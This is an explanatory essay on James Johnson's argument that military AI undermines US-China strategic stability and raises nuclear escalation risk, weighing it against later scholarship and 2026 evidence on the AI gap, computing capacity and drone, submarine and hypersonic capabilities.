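# James Johnson on AI and Strategic Stability Between the United States and China

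## Who is James Johnson, and what does he mean by a threat to strategic stability?

James Johnson is a scholar of strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen who writes about artificial intelligence (AI) and the risk of nuclear war. His central claim is that military AI intensifies the rivalry between the United States and China and makes a conventional (non-nuclear) war between them more likely to turn nuclear. He made this argument mainly in two articles, published in 2019 and 2020, when, by his account, other scholars had given the question little attention.

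Johnson studied US-China military relations before he turned to AI. He holds a doctorate from the University of Leicester, speaks fluent Mandarin, and published *The US-China Military and Defense Relationship during the Obama Presidency* in 2018. He began to focus on AI as a postdoctoral fellow at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in Monterey, California, and both articles date from that period. He later taught at Dublin City University. The University of Aberdeen now lists him as Senior Lecturer and Director of Strategic Studies, and as an adviser to the US Department of Defense, the UK Ministry of Defence and NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. His books on AI are *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (2021), *AI and the Bomb* (2023) and *The AI Commander* (2024). Since 2024 he has written mostly about how people and machines might make decisions together in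 a nuclear crisis.

In *The End of Military-Techno Pax Americana?* (2019), Johnson asks why Washington sees China's progress in dual-use AI (AI with civilian and military uses) as a threat to America's first-mover advantage, the lead a state gains by developing or fielding a technology before its rivals. He answers that the competition will probably narrow the technological gap between the two countries, and that Washington will treat even small Chinese advances as threats to national security.

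*Artificial Intelligence: A Threat to Strategic Stability* was the feature article of Strategic Studies Quarterly's spring 2020 issue. In it, Johnson argues that building AI into conventional weapons such as drone swarms and hypersonic missiles raises the risk of nuclear war, because states mix their nuclear and conventional forces and because AI speeds up the fighting.

### Strategic stability

Suppose two countries each keep ten nuclear missiles at a single base, and each knows where the other's base is. Whoever fires first can destroy the other side's missiles and escape retaliation. Even if neither government wants a war, in a crisis each has to ask whether the other is about to fire, and each knows it could lose its whole arsenal by waiting. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

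Now suppose each country moves five of its missiles onto submarines that the other cannot find. A first strike no longer benefits the attacker, because the missiles on the submarines would survive and could hit the attacker's cities. Each country has gained a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. The two countries also have crisis stability, which means that neither gains by striking first in a crisis. Strategic stability is the wider condition in which nuclear-armed rivals deter each other and neither has good reason to start a nuclear war.

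A country can therefore be safer when its enemy's weapons are safe from attack. Schelling recalled in his foreword to Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013) that Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told the Senate he was pleased that the Soviet Union was making its nuclear forces invulnerable. Some senators asked why he did not prefer a vulnerable enemy. McNamara replied that the Soviets would not think of attacking unless they believed they were vulnerable to an American first strike.

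Johnson argues that AI can push the two countries from the submarines back towards the single base, even without improving nuclear weapons. If AI helps conventional weapons find and destroy a government's hidden missiles, or merely leads the government to believe they could, that government may adopt launch on warning, which means firing its nuclear weapons when it detects an incoming attack, before the attack lands. At the extreme, it may strike first.

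Johnson does not adopt a single definition of strategic stability. He remarks in a footnote that scholars have defined it in many ways, and refers the reader to the Colby and Gerson volume. Gerson writes there that strategic stability has no universally accepted definition and that there is no agreed way to measure it. In another chapter, *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, Acton (2013) reports three broad uses of the term. The narrowest is the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build up a nuclear force. A broader one is the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and the broadest is a world or region in which states live in peace and harmony. Acton also notes a debate in China over whether the concept fits US-China relations, since many Chinese authors think it presupposes a rough balance of power.

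The looseness makes Johnson's thesis harder to test, because the same events can count for it, against it or not at all, depending on which use of the term is applied. Suppose the United States fields drones that might be able to track Chinese submarines, and China responds by building more submarines. On the narrowest of the three uses, this is a loss of stability, because China now has an incentive to enlarge its nuclear force. On crisis stability alone, the effect could be nil or even favourable, because the larger fleet may make China more confident of its second strike. On the broadest use, the drones hardly matter, since relations were not harmonious to begin with.

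In practice, Johnson uses the term in something closer to its narrow sense. He warns of launch on warning, the withdrawal of pledges not to use nuclear weapons first, plans for fighting a nuclear war, and a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Read this way, his thesis is about incentives to use nuclear weapons first, and one could at least look for evidence in what states do with their nuclear forces.

Definitions of strategic stability still differ. *Introduction: Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), which opens a roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review*, defines it as a condition in which rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from the same roundtable, Horowitz (2026) prefers a definition under which countries perceive a stable balance of power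 and see no need to start or escalate any war unless they deliberately choose one. Horowitz adds that scholars still lack the evidence to assess AI's effect on stability empirically, because AI's integration into the nuclear domain is at too early a stage.

### Escalation that nobody wanted

Johnson is mainly concerned with wars that escalate without anyone deciding to escalate them. The usual terms for this come from *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan et al., 2008), a RAND Corporation study that Johnson cites.

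Inadvertent escalation happens when one side deliberately does something that it does not expect the other side to see as escalatory. In late 1950, during the Korean War, United Nations forces drove deep into North Korea. Their leaders considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. China found the advance intolerable and sent in its army, and two more years of war followed. Beijing had tried to signal its intention beforehand, but too subtly, and did not realise that Washington had missed the message.

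Accidental escalation results from an event nobody intended, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised act. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz, its bombing campaign against British cities.

Accidental and inadvertent escalation need different remedies. Better training, more reliable equipment and tighter rules of engagement reduce accidents, such as an autonomous drone attacking the wrong ship. They do little about inadvertent escalation, in which everything works as planned but one side is mistaken about the other. For example, a commander might order a strike on an air-defence radar without knowing that the enemy also relies on it to detect nuclear attack. To avoid such mistakes, Morgan and colleagues argue, each side has to learn where the other's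 thresholds lie.

Johnson expects AI to add to both risks, but his main claim is about inadvertent escalation. In the 1980s, the political scientist Barry Posen warned that in a conventional war in Europe, NATO would attack Soviet air-defence radars and missile submarines for ordinary military reasons, and that Moscow might take the losses as preparation for a nuclear first strike. Johnson cites Posen when he defines inadvertent escalation, and his own argument is much like Posen's, with China in place of the Soviet Union.

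What makes such misreadings possible is entanglement, which Johnson also calls "commingling". He counts three things under the word:

- Delivery systems that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Johnson calls these "dual-use"; the clearer term is dual-capable. A country that sees such a missile coming cannot tell which kind of attack it faces.
- Nuclear and conventional forces that share bases or support systems, so that a strike on one damages the other.
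- Conventional threats to nuclear weapons and to their command and warning systems, meaning the sensors, communications and headquarters through which a state detects attacks and directs its forces.

This is a wide definition. A state could remove the ambiguity of a dual-capable missile by giving it only one kind of warhead, and could move its conventional units away from its nuclear ones. Neither step would protect its nuclear forces from an enemy whose conventional weapons could destroy them, and AI could add most to this threat. In *Entanglement*, a Carnegie Endowment volume, Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov describe the danger from the Russian side. They think that politicians and military experts underestimate it because of a deep-rooted belief that any escalation would be deliberate.

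### Four premises about military AI

Johnson opens the 2020 article with four premises about what AI does when militaries use it. His later argument depends on them, but some are better supported than others.

Johnson argues that AI matters because it strengthens weapons that already exist. He writes that it "does not exist in a vacuum" and will probably not transform strategy on its own. Militaries will use it to improve sensors, guide missiles, coordinate drones and shorten the time between detecting a target and attacking it. This seems right. But computers in general were already making wars faster and mixing nuclear and conventional systems, and Johnson concedes that these trends "would have likely occurred whether AI were involved or not". He calls AI a "force multiplier" of the trends, not their origin. To know how much danger AI adds, we would need an estimate of how the same crisis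 would unfold without it, and Johnson doesn't give one.

He also holds that beliefs about AI matter as much as its real performance. If Chinese leaders think that American drones can find their submarines, they may act on that fear even if the drones cannot. This makes his thesis more plausible, since much of the technology he discusses did not yet work when he wrote. It also means that evidence about what officials in Beijing and Washington believe would test the thesis better than trials of the drones. Johnson acknowledges that testing his submarine scenario would require a better understanding of Chinese thinking. Horowitz has since added that people tend to overrate a new technology in its early years and may underrate it later, once it has improved.

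Johnson also assumes that competition among several nuclear powers makes AI's effects worse, though he mostly asserts this rather than arguing for it. The assumption is reasonable, since states have little reason to fear a friendly state's faster missiles, but it means that he treats much of the danger as political from the start.

Finally, Johnson expects rivalry to tempt states into fielding AI before it is safe. He quotes Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to a machine, but might have to reconsider how to compete if a rival proved more willing to do so. Johnson's footnotes include a case in which a military resisted this temptation. In 1991 the US Air Force cancelled Tacit Rainbow, a missile programme with autonomous features, largely because of the risk of error. He also expects Pentagon rules and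 the habits of the armed services to hold back the adoption of AI. Johnson considers the early use of unsafe AI "in the context of nuclear weapons" the most pressing risk to nuclear security, although his detailed cases concern conventional weapons.

### The AI of 2019

Johnson was writing about the AI of 2019, narrow machine learning software that learns one kind of task, such as recognising a target, from large sets of data. He writes that this software fails in unfamiliar conditions, cannot explain its conclusions and absorbs biases, and that an enemy can corrupt the data it learns from. He adds in a footnote, citing a 2014 study of AI predictions, that most experts think general AI, with a range and flexibility like those of the human mind, is at least several decades away, if it comes at all.

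Johnson's argument does not depend on general AI, so its arriving earlier than those experts expected would not refute the argument. Several of the dangers he describes arise because machine learning is unreliable, and these should shrink if the systems become dependable. But more capable AI would, if anything, increase the fear that an enemy could use it to find hidden missiles.

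## Does Johnson think AI will end American military dominance?

Johnson expects AI to shrink the American military lead over China, but he does not predict that the lead will disappear. He posed that as a question in the title of his 2019 article, *The End of Military-Techno Pax Americana?*, and left it open when he reworked the argument for a 2022 handbook chapter, *The US, Indo-Pacific, AI and Emerging Security Technologies*. He writes in the chapter that if China catches up in AI, it is unclear whether America's other advantages would be enough to prevent a shift in the military balance.

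"Pax Americana", Latin for "American peace", is the international order that American power has upheld since 1945. The name echoes the Pax Romana, the long peace that Rome imposed on its empire. "Military-techno" refers to the part of American dominance that comes from having better military technology than anyone else.

Johnson uses the concept of polarity, the number of great powers in the international system, to consider what might replace American dominance. Europe before 1914 was multipolar, with several great powers. The Cold War was bipolar, and the Soviet collapse in 1991 left a unipolar system with the United States as the only great power. Johnson asks whether the rivalry with China will produce a new bipolar order or a multipolar one.

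Technology is only one source of power. The Soviet Union was much poorer than the United States throughout the Cold War, and in its last two decades it fell further behind in technology. Most scholars still count it as one of two poles until the end, because its armed forces could check American power. So China would not make the world bipolar just by matching American AI. Johnson does not say in the chapter how strong a state must be to count as a pole.

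### Commercial AI spreads, military AI concentrates

The narrowing that Johnson forecast in 2019 extends beyond the two great powers. He expects competition in dual-use AI to also strengthen smaller states with advanced technology, though to a lesser extent. In the chapter, he explains that commercial firms drive much of the progress in AI, so the knowledge spreads across many industries and countries. A small state can buy image-recognition software or hire people to write it, whereas one that wanted stealth aircraft had to repeat years of expensive military research.

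For this reason Johnson thinks comparisons with the US-Soviet space race are misleading. He expects South Korea, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand to become pioneers in dual-use AI over time, which would push the international system towards multipolarity. His examples are modest, though. Singapore's national AI programme was worth US$110 million, and he concedes that South Korea lags behind because of underinvestment.

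AI built specifically for military use is harder to acquire than civilian AI. If a small state obtained software that recognises ships in photographs and wanted to put it in a missile, it would need processors that fit inside the missile, software that still works when the enemy uses decoys, and engineers who can make the two run together reliably. Johnson names three such constraints in the chapter: hardware, the complexity of machine learning algorithms, and the resources and know-how to deploy them. He thinks these constraints will concentrate military AI in the United States and China, and to a lesser extent Russia, which would be a tendency toward bipolarity. They also slow China, which cannot turn its strengths in 5G networks, facial recognition and mobile payments into weapons without specialised research and dedicated hardware.

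Johnson expects US-China bipolarity in the "short-to-medium term" and a larger role for smaller states later, as commercial AI spreads. The two tendencies are compatible because they concern different kinds of AI and different periods.

But Johnson doesn't date the medium or long term, which makes the forecast hard to refute. If the United States and China still dominate military AI in 2035, he can say the medium term isn't over, and if South Korea has joined them by then, he can say the long term has begun. His forecast that the gap between the United States and China will narrow is easier to test, since the gap could stay the same or widen. So is his forecast that Washington will treat Chinese advances as a threat, since American officials might not see an advance that way.

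### Why small advances alarm Washington

Johnson expects Washington to view even small Chinese advances "through a military lens", because it fears losing its first-mover advantage. In 2017, for example, a Chinese state-run investment company, Haiyin Capital, outmanoeuvred the US Air Force over AI software made by the American company Neurala. Johnson presents such incidents as typical of what worries Washington, though a single investment in a small company hardly alters the balance of power. He describes the American response, including restrictions on the telecoms company Huawei and on Chinese chipmakers, as increasingly "draconian".

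Johnson thinks such restrictions feed a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe, so the other responds in kind and both end up worse off. For instance, Washington might restrict chip sales to protect its lead. Beijing might then conclude that the United States wants to keep it weak and spend more on its own chips and on military AI, which Washington would take as proof that it was right to worry.

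Strictly speaking, a security dilemma requires that both states mainly want to be safe. But Johnson also describes American policy as an effort to preserve hegemony. If Washington wants to stay dominant and Beijing wants to end that dominance, they have a real conflict of interest, and reassurance would help less than it would in a security dilemma.

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* offers better evidence for the Chinese half of the spiral than Johnson had. It examines 140 Chinese articles on military AI, published between 1988 and 2022 and written mostly by military officers, defence engineers and academics. The writers showed little interest in the subject until 2015. Their interest grew after the Pentagon's "Third Offset" strategy, a plan to keep ahead of China and Russia through new technology, and the victories of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board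 game Go. Many saw the American strategy as an attempt to widen the gap and urged China to hurry. Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defence University warned that a country that falls behind in military AI may never catch up, because war may not leave it enough time.

The same writers admired American AI and treated it as a model. They mostly wrote of catching up with the United States, at a time when many people in Washington said that China had already won. This is close to what one would expect from Johnson's argument, with each side alarmed that the other is ahead. However, the sample probably exaggerates the urgency, because people who write about military AI tend to believe in it. The articles also do not represent official policy.

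In the chapter, Johnson lists what American analysts and policymakers have proposed: war games about AI, more research money, support for universities to keep talent in the country, and work on fail-safe technology. He also cites General John Allen and the AI executive Amir Husain, who want the United States to push "further and faster". He does not argue for any of these proposals, and his own remarks lean towards restraint. He calls Washington's tone "alarmist" and suggests that its slower pace may produce better tools in the long run without giving up safety, provided that fear of China does not lead it to abandon that pace.

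Johnson also warns against calling fast competition an "arms race". He writes that it is not necessarily one, and that the label may lead militaries to adopt doctrines that make a real arms race, or a war, more likely. He quotes Jack Shanahan, the former head of the Pentagon's AI centre, who called the rivalry "strategic competition, not an arms race". Yet Johnson himself refers to "the global AI arms race" a few pages later.

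### Objections

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that advanced weapons have become much harder to copy. Before the First World War, Germany quickly matched Britain's new Dreadnought battleships. China has had far more trouble matching the American F-22 fighter, despite extensive cyber-espionage, because much of the necessary knowledge lies in the experience of engineers and firms rather than in blueprints.

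Johnson cites Gilli and Gilli's article in the chapter and partly agrees with it, writing that industrial espionage can take China only so far. His forecast of a narrowing gap is mainly about commercial AI, and fighter jets have no civilian version to learn from. But if the article is right, the obstacles to military AI will hold back China as well as South Korea. The United States could then stay ahead of both, which is a problem for his bipolar forecast.

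Brooks and Wohlforth (2023), in *The Myth of Multipolarity*, go further and reject both of the futures that Johnson considers. They accept that the United States is less dominant than it was twenty years ago, but think it remains well above China and that no other country or alliance can match it. Much of Johnson's chapter, which he wrote before their article appeared, is consistent with their view. He points out that even if China overtook the United States in emerging technologies, it would still trail in research and intelligence budgets, academic research and cyber capabilities. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a pole. Critics of the unipolar view answer that the United States still struggles to contain China despite a defence budget near a trillion dollars, and would not struggle if it had no peer.

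*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) is the most useful of the three for judging Johnson because it explains when a first-mover advantage should last. If militaries can adapt commercial AI, it will spread quickly and the advantage will be short. If the important military uses need separate defence research, or if computing power becomes too expensive for all but the richest countries, early leaders will keep their lead for longer. Johnson's two tendencies closely match these scenarios, but he expects both, while Horowitz treats them as alternatives and doesn't predict which will prevail.

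Horowitz adds that inventing a technology matters less than using it well. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but saw it mainly as a base for planes that spotted targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies used it as a floating airfield and changed naval warfare. Johnson agrees that doctrine and organisation will determine who benefits from AI. This limits what one can learn from comparing AI models, since a country could have the best models but an army that uses them badly.

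### Has the gap narrowed?

For much of 2026, AI seemed likely to end American military dominance. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported that the index put the gap at 2.7% in March, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. American private investment in AI was 23 times China's. In October, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the gap was about 3%, the lowest on record.

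Then the company Artificial Analysis made its widely used ranking harder, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more questions that developers cannot see in advance. According to the Chinese entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng's *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the new tests. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and came twelfth, down from fourth under the old tests. When a test is too easy, scores bunch near the top, and the percentage gap shrinks even if the weaker model has not caught up.

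A lag measured in months is harder to distort in this way. The research group Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen. In November 2026, Dan Wang put the lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. On this measure, China has stayed close behind without closing the gap. This supports Johnson's view that a lead in commercial AI is hard to keep for long, because seven months is short compared with the years militaries usually take to field a new weapon. It gives weaker support to his forecast that the gap will narrow.

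The lead may also become easier to keep. Qi suggests that if the best models help to build their successors, whoever has them could also develop new ones faster, though he says there is not yet enough evidence that this has happened. Johnson wrote about narrow software that could not do research, so he did not have to account for this possibility.

The gap was larger in cyberattack ability, which has obvious military uses. When American and British government institutes tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, it scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). This fits Johnson's point that commercial strength does not automatically become military strength, although Kimi K3 is a commercial model and the Chinese military may have better tools.

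There is little sign so far of the smaller pioneers that Johnson expects. The Stanford index counts 95 notable models worldwide in 2025, according to Fudan University. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that 50 of them were American and 30 Chinese, which leaves about 15 for everyone else. Smaller states can still get good AI, however. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and later that month posted its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). Epoch AI finds that the best models with downloadable weights trailed the best closed ones by only about four months in early 2026. Commercial AI has therefore spread much as Johnson said it would, but other countries mostly use it rather than invent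 it.

### Who has the computers?

Of Johnson's three constraints, hardware is the easiest to measure. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images to count its cooling units, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. They concluded that the site has the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The true figure could be between 36,000 and 141,000, but even the highest would be only about an eighth of Colossus 2. They found just two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed the Horinger site.

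The gap in total national computing capacity is smaller. Wang estimates that the United States has seven times as much as China, and Parrack (2026) estimates nine times as much in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* Chinese chipmakers are unlikely to change this soon. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, and they expect export controls to keep Huawei from catching up.

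So hardware does concentrate AI, as Johnson says, but it gives the United States an advantage over China as well as giving both countries an advantage over everyone else. If computing power decided military strength, these figures would suggest a unipolar world more than a bipolar one. They are only indirect evidence about weapons, because a drone that recognises targets needs far less computing power than a system like Claude. China may have more than enough for the weapons it wants to build.

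### Washington's restrictions

Johnson's forecast about Washington's reaction has held up well. The American and British institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) a week after Moonshot released the model. According to Huxiu's summary, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, judged in 2026 that Chinese AI was three to twelve months behind, yet urged the government to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. But neither case proves that American officials treat trivial advances as threats. Kimi K3 was probably the most capable Chinese model at the time, and testing its hacking skills was a reasonable precaution.

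Export controls are stronger evidence that ordinary commercial computing has become a security matter, as Johnson expected. The United States limits sales of advanced AI chips to China and, as Qi notes, has further restricted Chinese companies' access to computing power abroad.

American restrictions may also work against Johnson's forecast of a narrowing gap. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and American efforts to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the output of American ones. Washington imposed these restrictions partly because it feared that the gap was narrowing, and if they succeed, they will help keep it open.

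## How could AI-equipped conventional weapons lead to nuclear war?

The route from AI to nuclear war in Johnson's 2020 article has four steps:

1. AI makes conventional weapons better at finding and reaching well-defended targets.
2. The weapons become able to find or disable the other side's nuclear forces, or at least seem able to.
3. The weaker side begins to doubt that it could retaliate after an attack.
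4. It adopts a riskier nuclear posture, such as launch on warning, or fires first in a crisis.

China is usually the weaker side in this account. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, puts its arsenal at about 620 nuclear warheads, while the think tank CNAS (2025) puts the American total at about 3,700. Johnson points out that the same technology therefore affects the two countries differently. Even if American underwater drones hunted only China's conventionally armed submarines, Chinese commanders might fear for their nuclear-armed ones, because China has so few of them.

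### Drone swarms

A swarm is a large group of drones that coordinate with one another. One cheap drone is no threat to a stealth fighter, but Johnson thinks that hundreds of them, using machine learning, might overwhelm even the heavily defended Chinese coast. He suggests four uses for swarms:

- They could search for mobile missile launchers and the command systems that support them.
- They could help nuclear or conventional missiles find their targets and get past missile defences.
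- They could attack or jam an enemy's defences and warning systems, opening the way for a larger strike. They could also defend against such a strike by intercepting missiles or acting as decoys.
- They could hunt submarines from the air, on the surface and underwater.

Launchers and submarines matter most for a second strike because they survive by hiding. To destroy a hidden launcher, an attacker has to see it, recognise it and hit it before it moves. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) examined how hard this would be.

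Launchers are getting easier to see. Satellite cameras need daylight and clear skies, which occur together over land only about 30% of the time. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, and small ones now cost $5–10 million each. Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of them could watch the Earth's surface continuously.

They are more sceptical about AI's part of the task, which is recognising launchers. The US Air Force trained a program to recognise a missile seen from an oblique angle, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above. The program was right 25% of the time but reported a 90% success rate. Even a program that mistook only one ordinary vehicle in 10,000 for a launcher could produce about 100 false targets for every real one, because there are so many other vehicles on the roads. The defender can also disguise its launchers. In the 1980s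 the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile launcher that looked like an ordinary lorry from the outside.

The attacker then has to hit the launcher. Long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, and the launcher can move away in that time. Armed drones already over China could strike sooner, but they would have to survive Chinese air defences, and the American drones meant for such missions were still experimental in 2024.

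The evidence about recognition deserves the least weight today because AI has improved enormously since it was gathered. The Air Force test dates from 2021 or earlier, and Fetter and Sankaran also rely on a 2020 study that called continued progress in deep learning unsustainable. But better software does not shorten a missile's flight, and the defender can use AI too, for instance to generate fake radio signals that imitate a real launcher's.

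### Can drones find submarines?

Johnson reports that experts disagree about whether large numbers of drones could leave nuclear-armed submarines with nowhere to hide. His main example of such a drone is Sea Hunter, an unmanned American ship for tracking submarines. Skeptics reply that the drones' sensors cannot reliably detect a submarine at depth, that batteries limit the drones' range, and that the ocean is too big to search.

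Drones might not have to search the whole ocean. Johnson cites John Gower, a British rear admiral, who thinks spreading sensors fairly evenly could be enough for a workable search plan in the open ocean. Drones could also wait at chokepoints, the narrow waters that submarines pass through after leaving port. Following a submarine from there is harder, and Johnson considers it implausible for the long-range drones of the time because they were too slow. Some of the experts he cites expected no reliable system for at least a decade, and that decade still has a few years left.

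Fetter and Sankaran show that the size of the ocean makes submarines hard to find. American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres and still reach targets in Russia. Even with a sensor that could reliably detect a submarine from five kilometres away, much farther than ordinary magnetic sensors can, scanning that area once a day would take 10,000 aerial drones or 100,000 underwater ones, all operating continuously. These numbers are comparable to the numbers of commercial aircraft in flight and ships at sea, respectively, at any moment.

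But this calculation is about American submarines. China keeps one of its six Type 094 missile submarines on patrol at a time, and the Type 094 is "two magnitudes noisier" than its American and Russian counterparts, according to *Is the Hunt Back On*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. Fetter and Sankaran accept that better sensors might catch even quiet submarines at a chokepoint such as the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines. So Johnson's worry is more plausible for China than the general argument about oceans suggests. AI could make China's submarines more vulnerable, but noise and geography would expose them to ordinary American anti-submarine forces even without it.

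### An illustration with 60 launchers

If an enemy can probably destroy most of a government's missiles, the average number of survivors is a poor guide to how frightened that government should be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 60 mobile launchers and that an attack has a 90% chance of destroying each one. On average 6 will survive, but the risk of losing all 60 depends on whether the launchers tend to survive or be destroyed together.

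If the losses are independent, whether each launcher survives depends on its own circumstances, such as being under a bridge or having just moved. The chance that none survives is 0.9 to the 60th power, or about 0.2%. Suppose instead that a single breakthrough in sensing has a 90% chance of working, and that it exposes every launcher if it works and none if it fails.

| | Independent losses | One breakthrough exposes all |
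|---|---|---|
| Average number of survivors | 6 | 6 |
| Chance that none survives | about 0.2% | 90% |
| Chance that all 60 survive | practically zero | 10% |

AI could move a real conflict towards the right-hand column, because an attacker would probably use the same software to look for every launcher. The defender may not know how good that software is. If its planners think there is a one-in-five chance that they are in the right-hand column, and that otherwise they are in the left, they should put the risk of losing every launcher at about 18%. That is about a hundred times the risk with independent losses, and almost all of it comes from their uncertainty about the software.

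Shared software can also fail everywhere at once. Fetter and Sankaran describe experiments in which small changes to an image that made one program misclassify it also made others misclassify it. A disguise that works for one launcher might work for all 60. In the right-hand column, the attacker therefore runs a 10% risk of facing the entire force, which is a terrible gamble if the missiles carry nuclear warheads.

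The example also shows why nuclear powers keep more than one kind of force. If the country added one submarine at sea with an independent 50% chance of surviving, the right-hand column's risk of losing everything would fall from 90% to 45%.

### Does the fear have to be justified?

Johnson's argument depends heavily on his premise that fear of AI can be dangerous even if the weapons do not work, because most technical evidence suggests that a disarming strike would fail. *The End of MAD* (Glaser 2025) introduces a set of articles on the subject and concludes from them that American prospects for limiting the damage from nuclear retaliation are "poor and declining".

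Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each side can devastate the other even after suffering a first strike. Glaser explains that during the Cold War there was near consensus that large, technologically advanced countries could not escape MAD. Tens or low hundreds of nuclear weapons could do catastrophic damage, so an attacker had to destroy almost all of its opponent's weapons. Small satellites, machine learning, cyber weapons and quantum technologies have reopened the debate. Cyberattacks, for instance, might in theory disable the command systems for missiles, submarines and bombers at once. But Fetter and Sankaran doubt that this would do much to tempt anyone into a nuclear first strike, because nobody can reliably test such an attack in peacetime.

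Leaders may not believe the experts, because a government cannot inspect its enemy's secret programmes and may think it has more to lose by underestimating them than by overestimating them. As the example of the 60 launchers shows, even a small chance of a breakthrough can make up most of the risk. So Johnson is right that unjustified fear can have real effects.

Whether those effects are destabilising depends on how the frightened government responds. It could build more missiles, hide them better or buy quieter submarines. These steps are expensive and may feed an arms race, but they make a first strike less attractive in a crisis. Launch on warning is more dangerous, because a false alarm could start a war. Johnson therefore needs to explain why a government would choose it over the safer options. One reason is lack of time, since a government can't build a submarine during a crisis.

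Johnson also writes that it would be "severely destabilizing" for a state to underestimate the threat from immature, accident-prone autonomous weapons. Overestimating AI may well be dangerous because it causes panic, and underestimating it because it causes recklessness. But if both count as destabilising, almost any belief about AI can seem to support his thesis.

A Chinese first strike is the hardest step to explain, because China could not disarm the United States with 620 warheads and would face devastating retaliation. Striking first makes sense only if Chinese leaders think they are about to lose their nuclear weapons anyway. CNAS considers this possible during a conventional war, in which continuing American strikes might threaten China's nuclear forces. Some Chinese missile systems and facilities serve both conventional and nuclear purposes, so an American attack on a conventional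 missile base, for example, might also destroy nuclear missiles. Fear of AI could make such losses look like part of a plan, but the strikes themselves would create most of the pressure to fire first.

### Hypersonic missiles

Johnson's other main case is the hypersonic glide weapon. A rocket carries it up, and it then glides and turns through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Johnson asks what Chinese leaders would know if their warning system detected one leaving the United States.

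At first, Chinese leaders would not know whether the weapon was heading for China, because it could change course. Johnson calls this destination ambiguity. Once it was clearly heading for China, they would still not know whether it would hit, for example, a conventional radar or a headquarters that controls nuclear weapons (target ambiguity), or whether its warhead was nuclear or conventional (warhead ambiguity). He expects leaders in this position to assume the worst.

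Fetter and Sankaran are much less alarmed. Over 8,500 kilometres, a glide weapon arrives only about three minutes sooner than an ordinary ballistic missile, and a ballistic missile on a lower path can arrive before it. Infrared satellites can detect both. Uncertainty about the target is dangerous only if a country retaliates before the weapon lands, and it could also be a reason to wait. They conclude that hypersonic weapons should not weaken nuclear deterrence and may strengthen it by helping a second strike get through missile defences.

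Johnson's argument concerns a China that doubts its ability to retaliate after a first strike, which would make it harder to wait before responding. Still, Chinese leaders could judge the threat partly by the number of incoming missiles. A single glide weapon could not destroy China's nuclear forces wherever it landed, but several hundred might, in which case their exact targets would hardly matter.

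American officials watching a Chinese missile may have more reason to wonder whether it carries a nuclear warhead than Chinese officials watching an American one. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the United States is concentrating on conventional glide weapons of short to medium range, while China and Russia are developing ones that can carry nuclear warheads.

Johnson allows that better Chinese warning systems could either calm a crisis or inflame it. If Chinese leaders received a false report of an American attack, good sensors would let them see that nothing was coming, which they could not check with poor ones. They would also be less afraid of a surprise attack, because they would probably have time to launch if one came. But they would also see launches they would previously have missed, and see them earlier, when it is least clear where a missile is going. If they planned to launch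 on warning, they would have to decide within minutes whether to do so, instead of waiting until after the explosion.

The three ambiguities would be much the same without AI. In the 2000s, the United States abandoned a plan to put conventional warheads on Trident submarine missiles because another country might have mistaken them for a nuclear attack, which is an example of warhead ambiguity. Johnson does expect AI to help glide weapons steer, correct their course in flight and follow moving targets, which would make them a greater threat to mobile launchers.

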